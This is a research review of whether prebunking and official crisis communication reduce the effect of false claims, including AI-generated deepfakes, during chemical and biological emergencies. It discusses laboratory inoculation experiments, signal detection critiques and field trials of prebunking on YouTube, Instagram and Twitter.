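# Preparing the public for AI-generated disinformation in chemical and biological emergencies: what the evidence shows

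## False claims in a chemical or biological emergency, and two ways to prepare for them

In December 2025, gunmen killed at least 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Days later, social media users shared a video in which Australia's federal police commissioner appeared to announce four arrests. The fact-checker Elmas found that the audio was AI-generated and the arrests had never happened (*AI used to put words into the mouth of police chief*, 2025).

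A false announcement of this kind could do more damage if the attack had released a toxic chemical or a pathogen. What people do in the minutes or days after a release affects how many of them are harmed, and a false claim can send them to the wrong place, keep them from treatment or turn them against responders. Planners class such attacks as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Chemical and biological emergencies can also be accidental or natural. In *Key Planning Factors and Considerations* (2024), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) counts any outbreak that affects people, natural or deliberate, as a biological incident. Much of the evidence therefore comes from accidents and ordinary epidemics.

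Authorities can prepare the public in two ways. One is prebunking, which means warning people beforehand about the false claims or tricks they are likely to meet. The other is improving official messages, before and during the emergency, so that sound instructions can compete with false ones. The question is whether either approach measurably reduces the effect of false claims in a real emergency, and whether the results would hold against AI-generated disinformation.

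Prebunking usually improves people's scores on tests of recognising manipulation, and official and expert messages have changed some behaviour during epidemics. Nobody has run a controlled trial of either during a chemical or biological attack, so the case for relying on them there is an inference, and it is weaker for the first minutes after a chemical release than for the weeks of an outbreak. The Greater London Authority's *Misinformation and disinformation in London* (GLA City Intelligence, 2026) takes a similar view of misinformation in general, calling the evidence on specific interventions underdeveloped.

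### The terms

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intent of the people who spread them. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread to deceive. *Handbook to combat CBRN disinformation* (Marelli and Diaz Garcia, 2022), written for a United Nations crime research institute, uses "misinformation" more narrowly, for falsehoods that nobody created to cause harm. The wider sense is more practical in an emergency, because a person who receives a false evacuation notice cannot see the motive behind it, and people who believe a planted claim soon spread it themselves.

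Misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), an account of the annual report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026). Marelli and Diaz Garcia's handbook gives an example from biosecurity. In 2021 a non-profit organisation ran a planning exercise about a fictional monkeypox attack. When a real outbreak came in May 2022, social media users shared the genuine exercise paper as proof that somebody had planned the outbreak. The handbook also explains that CBRN threats attract such claims because the substances are dangerous and sometimes invisible, which makes them good material for spreading fear. People can see a flood, but they often have to rely on others to tell them whether the air in their street is safe.

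*A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) divides prebunking into three parts: a warning that someone may try to mislead the audience, a refutation, and a weakened, harmless example of the falsehood, like the small dose in a vaccine. Prebunking comes in two forms.

Fact-based prebunking refutes a specific false claim that its makers expect to spread. Such claims are sometimes predictable. In the 1800s, a rumour held that the smallpox vaccine, which was derived from cowpox, turned people into human-cow hybrids. Harjani and colleagues argue that this made the later rumour that Covid-19 vaccines alter people's DNA reasonably predictable. They also describe a broader "issue-based" form, which challenges the narrative behind many separate claims. Technique-based prebunking teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as fearmongering,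 impersonation of a trusted body, or a false choice between two options, whatever the subject.

A fact-based message may offer little protection if the forecast of which false claims would spread was wrong. A technique-based message carries over to new subjects but supplies no facts about them. For example, someone who spots the fearmongering in a post about poisonous smoke still does not know whether to stay indoors.

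Debunking corrects a false claim after people have seen it. Nobody has to predict the claim in advance, but debunking takes time, and people often keep relying on a claim after seeing it corrected.

Crisis risk communication is what authorities tell the public during an emergency about the danger and what to do. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) builds its manual on the subject, *CERC* (2018), around six principles:

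- *Be first.* Give out information quickly, because the first source people hear often becomes the one they prefer.
- *Be right.* Say what is known, what is not known, and what officials are doing to fill the gaps.
- *Be credible.* Stay honest and truthful throughout the crisis.
- *Express empathy.* Acknowledge in words what people are suffering and feeling.
- *Promote action.* Give people something meaningful to do, which calms anxiety and restores some sense of control.
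- *Show respect.* Treat people with particular care when they feel vulnerable, since this wins their cooperation.

A related CDC guide acknowledges that speed and accuracy conflict. If officials withhold facts, people with worse motives may fill the gap, but officials who speak early may turn out to be wrong. CDC's solution is to treat honesty about what is still unknown as part of being accurate. All six principles are advice, which the manual bases on psychology and lessons from past responses. Experiments and incident records are needed to show whether following them changes what people do when a false message is competing for their attention.

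Pre-incident information is advice on protective actions that the public receives before any emergency. Unlike prebunking, it need not mention false claims. In *Communicating with Diverse Populations Before, During and After CBRN Events*, a report for a network of cities that prepare for terrorism, Pearce (2025) writes that authorities seldom give such advice for CBRN events, partly because they worry about frightening people. The research she reviews suggests that this worry is mostly misplaced, because effective pre-incident information does not make people see terrorism as a greater risk and can raise trust in official guidance. The harder problem is that people are unlikely to take in or act on the advice unless they feel some threat and believe that the recommended action works.

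### Minutes and weeks

In a chemical release, Britain's emergency services treat the first 15 minutes after exposure as the most critical for saving lives, according to JESIP's *Initial Operational Response (IOR) to Incidents Suspected to Involve Hazardous Substances* (2024). People should get away from the substance, take off their outer clothing, and remove the substance from their skin with something dry and absorbent, rinsing with water if the skin itches or hurts. The guidance starts with what people can do for themselves partly because specialist decontamination units can take a long time to set up, as *Mass casualty decontamination following a chemical incident* explains.

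Officials can say very little to the wider public in that time. Chemical incidents often come with little or no warning, according to FEMA's *Recognize the Importance of Communications*, and responders may not yet know what the substance is or where it is still leaking. A call handler can advise the first people who ring, but a press conference or published correction will reach most of those exposed too late, so what people already know matters a great deal. The volunteer trial *A controlled cross-over study* supports this: improvised decontamination removed a test substance from skin, though not completely, and people could in principle start it without responders if they had learned how beforehand.

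Some of the right advice, however, depends on where a person is. FEMA notes that people close to a release may do best to shelter indoors, while people further away, who have more time, should leave. In a dense city, rapid evacuation may be impractical, and buildings give considerable protection against an outdoor cloud. A false message telling everyone to leave can therefore be both harmful and plausible, because it would be good advice for somebody a few miles away.

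A biological emergency unfolds over days or weeks. Symptoms may take hours or days to appear, and victims of a covert release may have scattered widely by the time they fall ill, as the chapter *Recognizing Covert Exposure in a Population* describes. Identifying the pathogen can take days and determining how easily it spreads can take months, according to FEMA's *Facts, Assumptions, and Critical Considerations*, so officials must make many decisions with incomplete information.

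The slower pace gives officials time to repeat a message, correct it and answer new rumours, but it also gives the rumours time to spread. Over that time officials also have to change their advice as evidence comes in, and anyone who wants to discredit them can present each change as an admission of lying. FEMA's *Communications for an Informed Public* recommends telling people from the start that guidance will be updated.

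The division is not strict. Some chemical agents take hours to produce symptoms, and the later stages of a chemical incident, when residents want to know whether they need treatment or can go home, can last long enough for repeated messages. The period with almost no time for correction is the first minutes after a chemical release.

### What a study can measure

Studies of false claims measure their results at five levels, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

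| Outcome level | What researchers measure | Why success may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Whether people spot manipulation in sample content | People can notice a trick and still accept the claim |
| Belief | Whether people think a claim is true | People can accept the facts and see no need to act |
| Intention | What people say they would do | Fear, haste or lack of means can stop them |
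| Behaviour | What people do | Too few may act, or mainly those who were never in danger |
| Population effect | Injuries, infections, the spread of disease, the load on hospitals | This is the result planners want, and the hardest to trace to one message |

Hospital load is on the list because a false claim can increase the number of low-risk patients, who seek hospital care after an incident although they were not exposed or need no treatment. This can delay care for the injured even if the claim harms nobody directly.

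Teaching people to recognize false content can increase their response bias, a general tendency to call content false, without improving their discernment, the ability to tell true or sound content from false or manipulative content. Suppose people look at ten false posts and ten true ones. Before a lesson, they call six of the false posts and two of the true posts false. After it, they call eight of the false posts and four of the true posts false. They now catch more falsehoods, but they also reject more true posts. The gap between the two figures is still four, so their discernment has not improved. Their greater response bias is dangerous in an emergency because the next post they reject may be a genuine instruction to stay indoors.

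People who intend to follow emergency advice may also not do so when the time comes. Researchers showed Britain's "Remove, Remove, Remove" advice on hazardous substances to a representative sample of 1,000 people, who said they would be willing and able to follow it in a real incident, according to CBRNE Central. But undressing in the street among strangers is harder than saying in a questionnaire that one would do it. Pearce points out that people living in poverty in crowded districts struggle to shelter or quarantine for long, however motivated they are. Self-reported knowledge may also be unreliable. In the focus group study *Public perceptions of emergency decontamination*, participants still felt more knowledgeable and confident three months later, but the researchers had not tested what they knew.

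To find out whether a message caused a change, researchers need to compare similar groups. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation are probably warier than those who skip it, so a later difference between the two groups might have nothing to do with the video. Random assignment solves this problem by using a lottery to decide who gets the message, which makes the groups alike on average in age, trust, caution and everything else. If they then differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause. Researchers can also assign whole districts or schools at random.

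Many people who are sent a message never see it. The intention-to-treat effect includes them, because it is the average effect over everyone assigned to receive the message. The review *Mass Casualty Decontamination Guidance and Psychosocial Aspects of CBRN Incident Management* describes a 2007 study by Hildebrand and Bleetman of public booklets on emergency actions, in which only 33% of British participants and 22% of Israeli participants remembered reading them. Suppose that a third of households read a leaflet and that reading it raises the share of people who act correctly by 12 percentage points. If the leaflet does nothing for everyone else, the intention-to-treat effect is a third of 12, or 4 points, and a government should expect that effect from posting the leaflet. Comparing readers with non-readers would bring back the original problem, because people choose whether to read the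 leaflet.

### What AI may change

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request, may change false claims during an emergency in five ways: speed, volume, tailoring to individuals, imitation of officials, and two-way conversation.

AI can make it harder for officials to follow the advice to be first, because someone with an AI tool can put out a plausible account of an attack while officials are still checking theirs. A large volume of false claims also strains any method that deals with them one at a time, including debunking and fact-based prebunking. The volume seems to be growing. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 by October 2025, according to Gulf Today. These figures cover only what one organisation chose to check, and the rise may partly reflect more practice at spotting AI. *UK urged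 to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports that researchers identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a part, though their presence does not show how much difference they made.

Tailoring means fitting a claim to one person's language, neighbourhood or fears. A prebunking video has to use a standard example, which may look quite different from the tailored claim a viewer sees.

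Fakes that imitate officials undermine the simplest instruction to the public, which is to wait for official word. People who know that fakes exist may also dismiss a real announcement. Chatbots can add to the confusion. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, wrongly labelled a genuine London police video as fake, and that the false claim drew two million views.

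The biggest change from older forms of disinformation is that a chatbot can answer each of a doubtful reader's objections with a new argument. A refutation that people learned in advance may not cover the second or third argument. Chatbots could also use this ability to give accurate advice, but that depends heavily on the information available to them. When Full Fact tested chatbots on several false claims, some repeated the claims at first and gave correct answers once its fact checks were online. During an outbreak, corrections can appear in time to improve the answers most people get, but a chatbot is unlikely to find a fact check in the first 15 minutes after a chemical release.

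## Laboratory experiments on prebunking

Most tests of prebunking are online experiments. Participants read a text, play a game or watch a short video, and then rate posts or headlines that the researchers chose. They usually get better at recognising the manipulation techniques they have just learned about. Researchers disagree about whether they also get better at telling true news from false, or only become more suspicious of all news.

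### Inoculation theory

The idea behind prebunking dates from 1961, when the psychologist William McGuire set out to protect what he called cultural truisms. These are beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares, so people rarely hear them challenged. Such beliefs can be easy to overturn because people who have never heard a counter-argument have no reply ready.

McGuire modelled his remedy on vaccination. As *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains, the challenge has to be too weak to change a person's mind but strong enough to make them think critically. In a modern prebunk, the forewarning creates a sense of threat, which should motivate people to defend themselves. The weakened example and the refutation then show them what to expect and how to answer it. When they later meet the full-strength falsehood, they should recognise it and argue against it in their minds.

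One example of prebunking is a 50-second video that Google ran as an advert before the 2024 European elections. It covers decontextualisation, which means presenting genuine material in a false setting. According to TIME, the video opens with the words "We are all at risk of manipulation online right now" and then lists signs to watch for, such as surprising content, an unreliable-looking source, or possibly altered or reused footage. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* sets out the same structure of forewarning, example and refutation for the campaign's videos.

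Early inoculations, such as McGuire's, were fact-based, meaning that they rebutted particular claims. Many recent ones are technique-based and teach people to recognise common methods of manipulation. Some also have people take part actively, usually by inventing misinformation in a game, on the theory that people remember a defence better if they have worked it out themselves. Researchers have relaxed the requirement that people be new to the falsehood. An inoculation can still help someone who has already seen it, much as some vaccines help people who are already infected.

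It is less clear what makes the protection last. In the classical account, the forewarning makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to look out for manipulation and resist it. In a rival account, memory matters more, and people resist for as long as they remember what they learned. A public campaign should therefore keep reminding people of the danger if motivation matters most, but keep repeating the lesson if memory does.

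### What games and videos achieve

Researchers usually report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. With a *d* of 0.5, a randomly chosen person from the trained group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the untrained group about 64% of the time. With a *d* of 0.2 the figure is 56%, and with no effect it is 50%.

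*Go Viral!*, one of the best-known inoculation games, deals with a health emergency, Covid-19. Cambridge psychologists developed it with the UK Cabinet Office. Players spend five minutes spreading falsehoods about the pandemic on a fictional social network, learning about fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. *Towards psychological herd immunity* (Basol, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reports two tests of the game.

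In the first test, 1,771 adult players rated three false and three genuine posts before and after the game, on a seven-point scale of how manipulative each post seemed. The average rating rose from 5.61 to 6.07 for the false posts, but only from 2.63 to 2.66 for the genuine ones. The test had no control group, so something other than the game may have caused the change. Only about 18% of the people who finished the game completed both surveys, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

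The second test was a randomised trial with 1,777 people, run in English, French and German. Some played *Go Viral!*, some read a set of UNESCO infographics about Covid-19 misinformation, and the rest played Tetris. Ratings of how manipulative the false posts were rose by 0.45 points among *Go Viral!* players, 0.18 among readers of the infographics and 0.08 among Tetris players. Compared with Tetris, the game had an effect size (*d*) of 0.56 and the infographics 0.17. But *Go Viral!* players also came to see genuine news as more manipulative, by 0.51 points against 0.15 in the Tetris group. In the better-designed of the two tests, the game therefore raised suspicion of real news about as much as suspicion of false news. This may be partly because the false posts already scored about 5.5 out of 7 and had less room to rise. The infographics did not make people more suspicious of genuine news.

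A week later, 606 of the British participants rated a new set of posts. Those who had played *Go Viral!* still found false posts more manipulative than the Tetris group did (*d* = 0.30), and they were no longer more suspicious of real news. Right after the game, players had also said they were slightly less willing to share misinformation (*d* = 0.15), but this effect did not last the week.

Watching a video takes less effort than playing a game. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. Across six randomised experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn, then rated ten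 invented posts. Each post appeared at random in either a manipulative version, which used the technique, or a neutral version of similar content and length. The researchers could therefore measure discernment directly, as the difference between the ratings of manipulative and neutral posts.

| What participants judged | Effect on discernment (*d*), lowest to highest of the six experiments |
|---|---|
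| Whether the post used the technique | 0.28 to 0.68 |
| Whether the post was trustworthy | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Whether they would share it | 0.10 to 0.34 |

The effects were largest for recognition, the skill the videos teach, and smaller for trust and sharing, where some individual results could have been due to chance. The gain in recognition was much smaller when two of the videos ran as adverts on YouTube than in the laboratory.

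The largest test of this kind, reported in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 19,735 people and covered three videos from Google's European campaign. The videos dealt with scapegoating, decontextualisation and the discrediting of opponents. They improved people's ability to spot manipulation, name the technique and make good decisions about sharing, with effect sizes (*d*) from about 0.08 to 0.38. The 50-second versions gave more consistent results than the 20-second versions, although both helped people identify the techniques. A *d* of 0.08 means that someone who had watched a video would outscore someone who had not about 52% of the time, which is hard to notice in any individual but could matter across a very large audience.

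Few experiments measure anything closer to behaviour than participants' ratings. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation posts in a simulated social media feed and recorded how they engaged with them. Inoculation reduced engagement more than labelling posts as false did. This is stronger evidence than questionnaire answers about sharing, although participants had nothing at stake in the simulated feed.

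The experiments also give some guidance on whether to refute particular claims or teach people to recognise misleading techniques. *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* compared a fact-based video, a video about rhetorical strategies and a mixture of the two. All three improved recognition of misinformation and increased willingness to be vaccinated, with no significant difference between them. The scripts may have been too alike for viewers to notice the contrast. Other research, cited in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), suggests that inoculation against specific content has larger effects. A fact-based prebunk is therefore probably the better choice for emergency planners when the false claim is easy to predict, as with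 rumours about a vaccine.

### Prebunking compared with debunking

In October 2022, researchers compared prebunking with debunking in an online experiment with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each participant read one misleading news article about climate change or Covid-19 vaccines. Some read a prebunk about common misleading strategies before the article, others read a debunk after it, and a control group read neither. Half of the prebunks and debunks named the European Commission as their source, and the other half named none.

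Prebunking and debunking both roughly halved the odds that a participant would strongly agree with the false claim. Debunking did slightly better. The share who agreed was about two percentage points lower than with prebunking, and the share who strongly agreed was about one point lower. Debunking also reduced people's intention to share the article approvingly by about three points more than prebunking did.

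Debunking's small advantage does not show that it is better to wait until a false claim has spread. The debunks answered the claim in the article and explained the misleading strategies, whereas the prebunks explained only the strategies, so the two differed in content as well as timing. Every participant in the debunking groups also received the correction immediately after reading the article, which no government could arrange in an emergency. Even with these advantages, debunking did only slightly better. In earlier studies, prebunking sometimes worked better and debunking sometimes did.

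Naming the Commission as the source made no difference overall. Debunks attributed to the Commission seemed to reduce the article's credibility less among people with little trust in the European Union, but the researchers measured trust only at the end, when the experiment itself might have affected the answers. Of the people who read a prebunk, 32% thought it was meant to manipulate them, compared with 26% of those who read a debunk. Because all the articles were misleading, the researchers could not tell whether either method also reduced belief in accurate reporting.

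### Forgetting and booster sessions

An attack could come years after a public campaign, so it matters how quickly people forget what they learned. Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 participants in total, following them for about a month. They tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the game *Bad News* (in which players pose as producers of fake news), and a video on emotional language. Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days.

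| Format | Effect (*d*) straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured in the main follow-up | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The rows are not directly comparable because the outcomes differed. For the text, researchers measured how well participants' estimates of scientific agreement held up after they read a misleading petition. For the game and the video, participants rated unfamiliar posts. But the direction within each row is clear. The text lost nearly half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks, which resembles an ordinary forgetting curve.

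The evidence on how long the effects of videos last is less consistent. In the fifth experiment, people who saw the video once kept 78% of the effect after 29 days. Yet in their discussion, Maertens and colleagues write that the effects of videos lost significance within two weeks without a booster. The difference may be because participants in the fifth experiment took a test straight after the video. The researchers count such a test as a kind of booster, because answering questions helps people remember. Someone who sees the video as an advert and scrolls on would not have that help.

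The experiments favour the memory account over the motivation account. For the video, the researchers compared three boosters: the original video again, a video that only reminded people of the threat, and a video that only reviewed how to spot emotional manipulation. The reminder of the threat improved neither motivation nor memory. The review of how to spot manipulation gave the best result, a *d* of 0.44, with no sign of decay. Across the experiments, how much people remembered was the best predictor of how well they resisted, and motivation seemed to help mainly by making the lesson easier to remember.

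However, better memory did not always produce better resistance. Watching the original video again improved memory about as much as the refresher did, but discernment was almost the same as without a booster (0.25 versus 0.23). A second session of *Bad News* also improved memory but had no detectable effect on ratings a month later. Boosters are a sensible precaution, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the text and one version of the video.

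A single campaign is therefore unlikely to protect people against false claims during an attack several years later. Health authorities would have time to repeat the lesson during an outbreak, but for a chemical release they would have to repeat it regularly beforehand, without knowing whether it would ever be needed.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War, can separate better discernment from greater response bias. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will never miss one, but shows no ability to tell aircraft from other blips.

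Signal detection theory assumes that every item produces some feeling of suspicion. False items tend to produce more of it than true ones, but the levels overlap. Each person calls an item false if the feeling exceeds their threshold. When someone's judgement improves, the difference in suspicion between false and true items grows. Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything has lowered their threshold, so they flag more true items as well as more false ones.

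Suppose that people flag 60% of false items and 30% of true items before training, and 70% of false items and 40% of true items afterwards. If a study reports only the figures for false items, the training looks like a success. Misinformation researchers usually call the ability to tell false items from true ones discernment, and signal detection theory calls it discrimination. To measure it, researchers convert each percentage into a *z* score, its position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations. The *z* scores for 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% are −0.524, −0.253, 0.253 and 0.524. Discrimination is the *z* score for false items flagged ("hits") minus the *z* score for true items flagged ("false alarms"), which in this example is 0.777 both before and after training.

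| | False items flagged | True items flagged | *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78 |
| After training | 70% | 40% | 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78 |
| If judgement had improved | 70% | 30% | 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05 |

Discrimination is 0.78 both times. The trained group is readier to say "false" and no better at knowing when to say it.

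Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this reasoning to five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated posts on seven-point scales, so the psychologists could calculate discrimination across every possible threshold. Their measure, which runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), can be read as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more credible than a randomly chosen false one.

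In the largest dataset, with 13,564 players of *Bad News*, discrimination between true and false items rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, while the tendency to call items false rose considerably more. In the randomised trial of *Go Viral!*, discrimination rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among the game's players. It also rose among those who played Tetris, from 0.84 to 0.86, presumably because people do better on a test they have already taken. The tendency to call items false increased clearly only among the *Go Viral!* players. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that, where the true and false items were comparable, the games had made people more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false.

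Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) raised a second challenge in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States, the fact-checks lowered the perceived accuracy of false claims by about 0.35 points on a four-point scale. Several of the interventions also lowered the perceived accuracy of true claims, by about 0.1 points. The pattern was similar in Poland, but the effects in Hong Kong were not significant. A follow-up in the United States found that both effects had disappeared after a week.

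This study, which critics of prebunking often cite, did not test inoculation. The closest it came to technique-based prebunking was a set of tips on how to spot fake news. The tips did not significantly increase scepticism of true claims in either the United States or Poland, but they did not help people tell true claims from false ones either. The study better supports the claim that talking about misinformation in general can make people doubt true information than the claim that inoculation games and videos do.

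Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using the same theory as the critics. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without increasing response bias. An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, covered 42 studies with 42,530 participants and also found a modest improvement in discernment, mostly in tests taken immediately after the inoculation.

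The new analysis has far more data than the critics had, but all of it comes from one extended research group. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that 33 similar studies may share a flaw, which combining them would not remove. For example, the false items might be easier to recognise than the ones people meet in real life. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also gives some reason for caution. An inoculation that encouraged people to think about accuracy helped them judge false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but the effect was small, at about 0.11. It did not help with true statements or with false statements that favoured action.

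*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that general scepticism may also result partly from how researchers design their studies. If most of the items in a test are false, for instance, it is sensible for participants to become more suspicious.

On balance, the evidence now suggests that prebunking somewhat improves discernment, and this evidence is stronger for videos than for games. If the videos had only made people more suspicious in general, they should have affected how people judged neutral posts as well as manipulative ones, but the gap between the two widened. This shows that people got better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, which is a different skill from telling true posts from false ones. For example, a false notice that the tap water is safe, written in the flat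 style of a water company, uses none of the techniques in the videos, so the videos may not help people spot it.

### The cost of a disbelieved warning

Genuine emergency warnings can look manipulative because they are urgent, describe something frightening, and often give people two options, one of them dangerous. In the experiments on emotional language, the acceptable posts were deliberately calm, so the results do not show how trained people would treat an alarming message that is true. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar video on Instagram, acknowledge in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* that content can be emotionally charged without being fallacious, but a short video has little time to teach that distinction.

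In the worked example, training that only makes people more suspicious raises the share who dismiss a true message from 30% to 40%. Among 10,000 people told to shelter from a toxic cloud, 1,000 more would ignore the instruction. The same training would lead 1,000 more people to reject a false all-clear. Greater suspicion therefore helps only if *F* × *h* is larger than *T* × *k*, where *F* and *T* are the numbers of false and true messages people receive, *h* is the harm from believing a false message, and *k* is the harm from dismissing a true one.

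In everyday life *T* is much larger than *F*, because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small loss of belief in true information can therefore outweigh a larger drop in belief in falsehoods. In the first minutes after a chemical release there may be only one true message, but *k* is very high, because people who dismiss that message may have no time to change their minds. AI could increase *F* by making false messages easier to produce. That would strengthen the case for suspicion, provided that people could still recognise the official message.

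*Go Viral!* players were most suspicious of genuine news right after the game, and this effect was gone a week later. If other prebunks work the same way, a lesson given at the start of an outbreak would be fresh in people's memories, but it could also make them more doubtful of official advice just as it first appears. The UNESCO infographics didn't have this side effect, but they raised suspicion of false posts only about a quarter as much as the game did.

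## Trials of prebunking on live social media

Researchers can make sure that participants in a laboratory experiment watch a whole prebunking video, but on a live platform the video is an advert, and most people skip it or scroll past. Researchers have tested prebunking adverts in three main trials. On YouTube, the adverts slightly improved people's ability to name a manipulation technique. On Instagram, the improvement looked much larger, but the comparison was weak. Only in the Twitter (now X) trial did researchers measure what people posted and shared. They found no measurable change, probably because very few of the people in the trial saw the video.

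| | YouTube (published 2022) | Instagram (published 2026) | Twitter (published 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | US adults who had recently watched political or news videos | UK users aged 18 to 34 | US followers of accounts that had posted misinformation |
| Whose results counted | 22,632 people who answered one question | 806 people who answered one question | Everyone on the researchers' lists, whether or not they saw the video |
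| Outcome | Naming the technique in a headline within 24 hours | Naming the technique after 1 to 10 days, and again after five months | Emotional language and links to unreliable sites |
| Result | About 5% better | 21 percentage points better | No measurable change |

### Recognising manipulation

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of their laboratory videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as skippable YouTube adverts. Over 15 days, YouTube showed them to about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, a random 30% of the viewers received one voluntary question. They saw a headline, such as a claim that the country must either improve education or deal with crime, and were asked which of four descriptions fitted it.

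Viewers gave the right answer about 5% more often than similar users who had not seen an advert. The effect size, Cohen's *h*, which compares two percentages, was 0.09. When about half of people answer correctly, that is a gap of 4 to 5 percentage points. The result was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. Van der Linden and colleagues later described the gain as 5% to 10%, but the effect varied widely between headlines, from an *h* of 0.01 to 0.21. It was larger for the false dichotomies video (0.13) than for the emotional language video (0.05).

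Every headline in the quiz used a manipulation technique, so the trial cannot show whether viewers became better at telling manipulative headlines from others or only more inclined to see manipulation in any headline. The viewers had also chosen not to skip the advert, while the control group had no such choice.

The Instagram trial took place in February 2025. Van der Linden and colleagues made a 19-second video that warned of emotional manipulation, using an invented headline linking yoga to cancer. It reached 375,597 people, but only the 45,285 (12%) who watched at least half were eligible for the poll that followed. Of the 403 who answered, 59.6% correctly identified the technique in a new headline, compared with 38.2% of the 403 respondents in the control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

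The 21-point gap is more than four times the YouTube result, and the design of the trial could explain much of it. Instagram's advertising system does not allow true random assignment, so the researchers assigned users by birth month, with those born in April, July or October as the control group. Birth month should have nothing to do with spotting manipulation, so comparing everyone in the two groups would have been a good substitute for random assignment. Instead, the researchers compared the control group only with people who had chosen to watch at least half of the video, and who were probably more interested in the subject to begin with.

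Only 0.85% of the viewers and 0.34% of the control group answered the poll. The researchers argue that any bias from choosing to answer is the same in both groups. But viewers were two and a half times as likely to answer, which suggests that the respondents in the two groups differed in more than whether they had seen the video.

The question was also a weak test. It had one headline and two answers to choose from, fearmongering and false dilemma. Most of the control group wrongly chose "false dilemma", so they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and they may have found the question confusing. Viewers may have done better only because one of the answers matched the subject of the video they had seen.

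The five-month result is surprising, because the effects of prebunking usually fade within weeks in laboratory studies. Both groups scored about six points higher than they had the first time, which suggests that different kinds of people were answering. The number of viewers who answered had fallen to 244, compared with 432 in the control group. If people who watch such adverts are already better at spotting fearmongering than people who don't, the gap between the groups would stay the same for five months even if the viewers had learned nothing from the video.

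The researchers also counted clicks on a link to learn more about prebunking. About 0.31% of adverts shown to viewers led to a click, compared with 0.11% in the control group. Clicking is a real behaviour, but this measure has the same weakness, because people who were already interested would be more likely to click.

### Posting and sharing

In October 2025, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* noted that few field studies of prebunking existed and that none had tested behaviour such as sharing misinformation. A month later, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, reported two Twitter campaigns that had tested such behaviour. They had preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

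The researchers began with 4,963 users whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation on Birdwatch, a Twitter program in which users label misleading posts. They collected these users' recent followers and removed likely bots and accounts with few followers, which left 967,640 accounts. The first campaign, in September 2021, used 200,000 of them, and the second, a year later, about 648,000. In each campaign, half the accounts were meant to see a 30-second video about emotional manipulation, and the other half a video about how children learn.

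The researchers then used software to score the emotions in each group's tweets and retweets, and checked links against NewsGuard, a service that rates the reliability of news sites. They expected the prebunking group to express less anger and fear and share fewer links to unreliable sites, but neither happened. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of tweets with links in each group led to an unreliable site. A follow-up survey found no improvement in recognising manipulation, but it produced only 68 valid responses.

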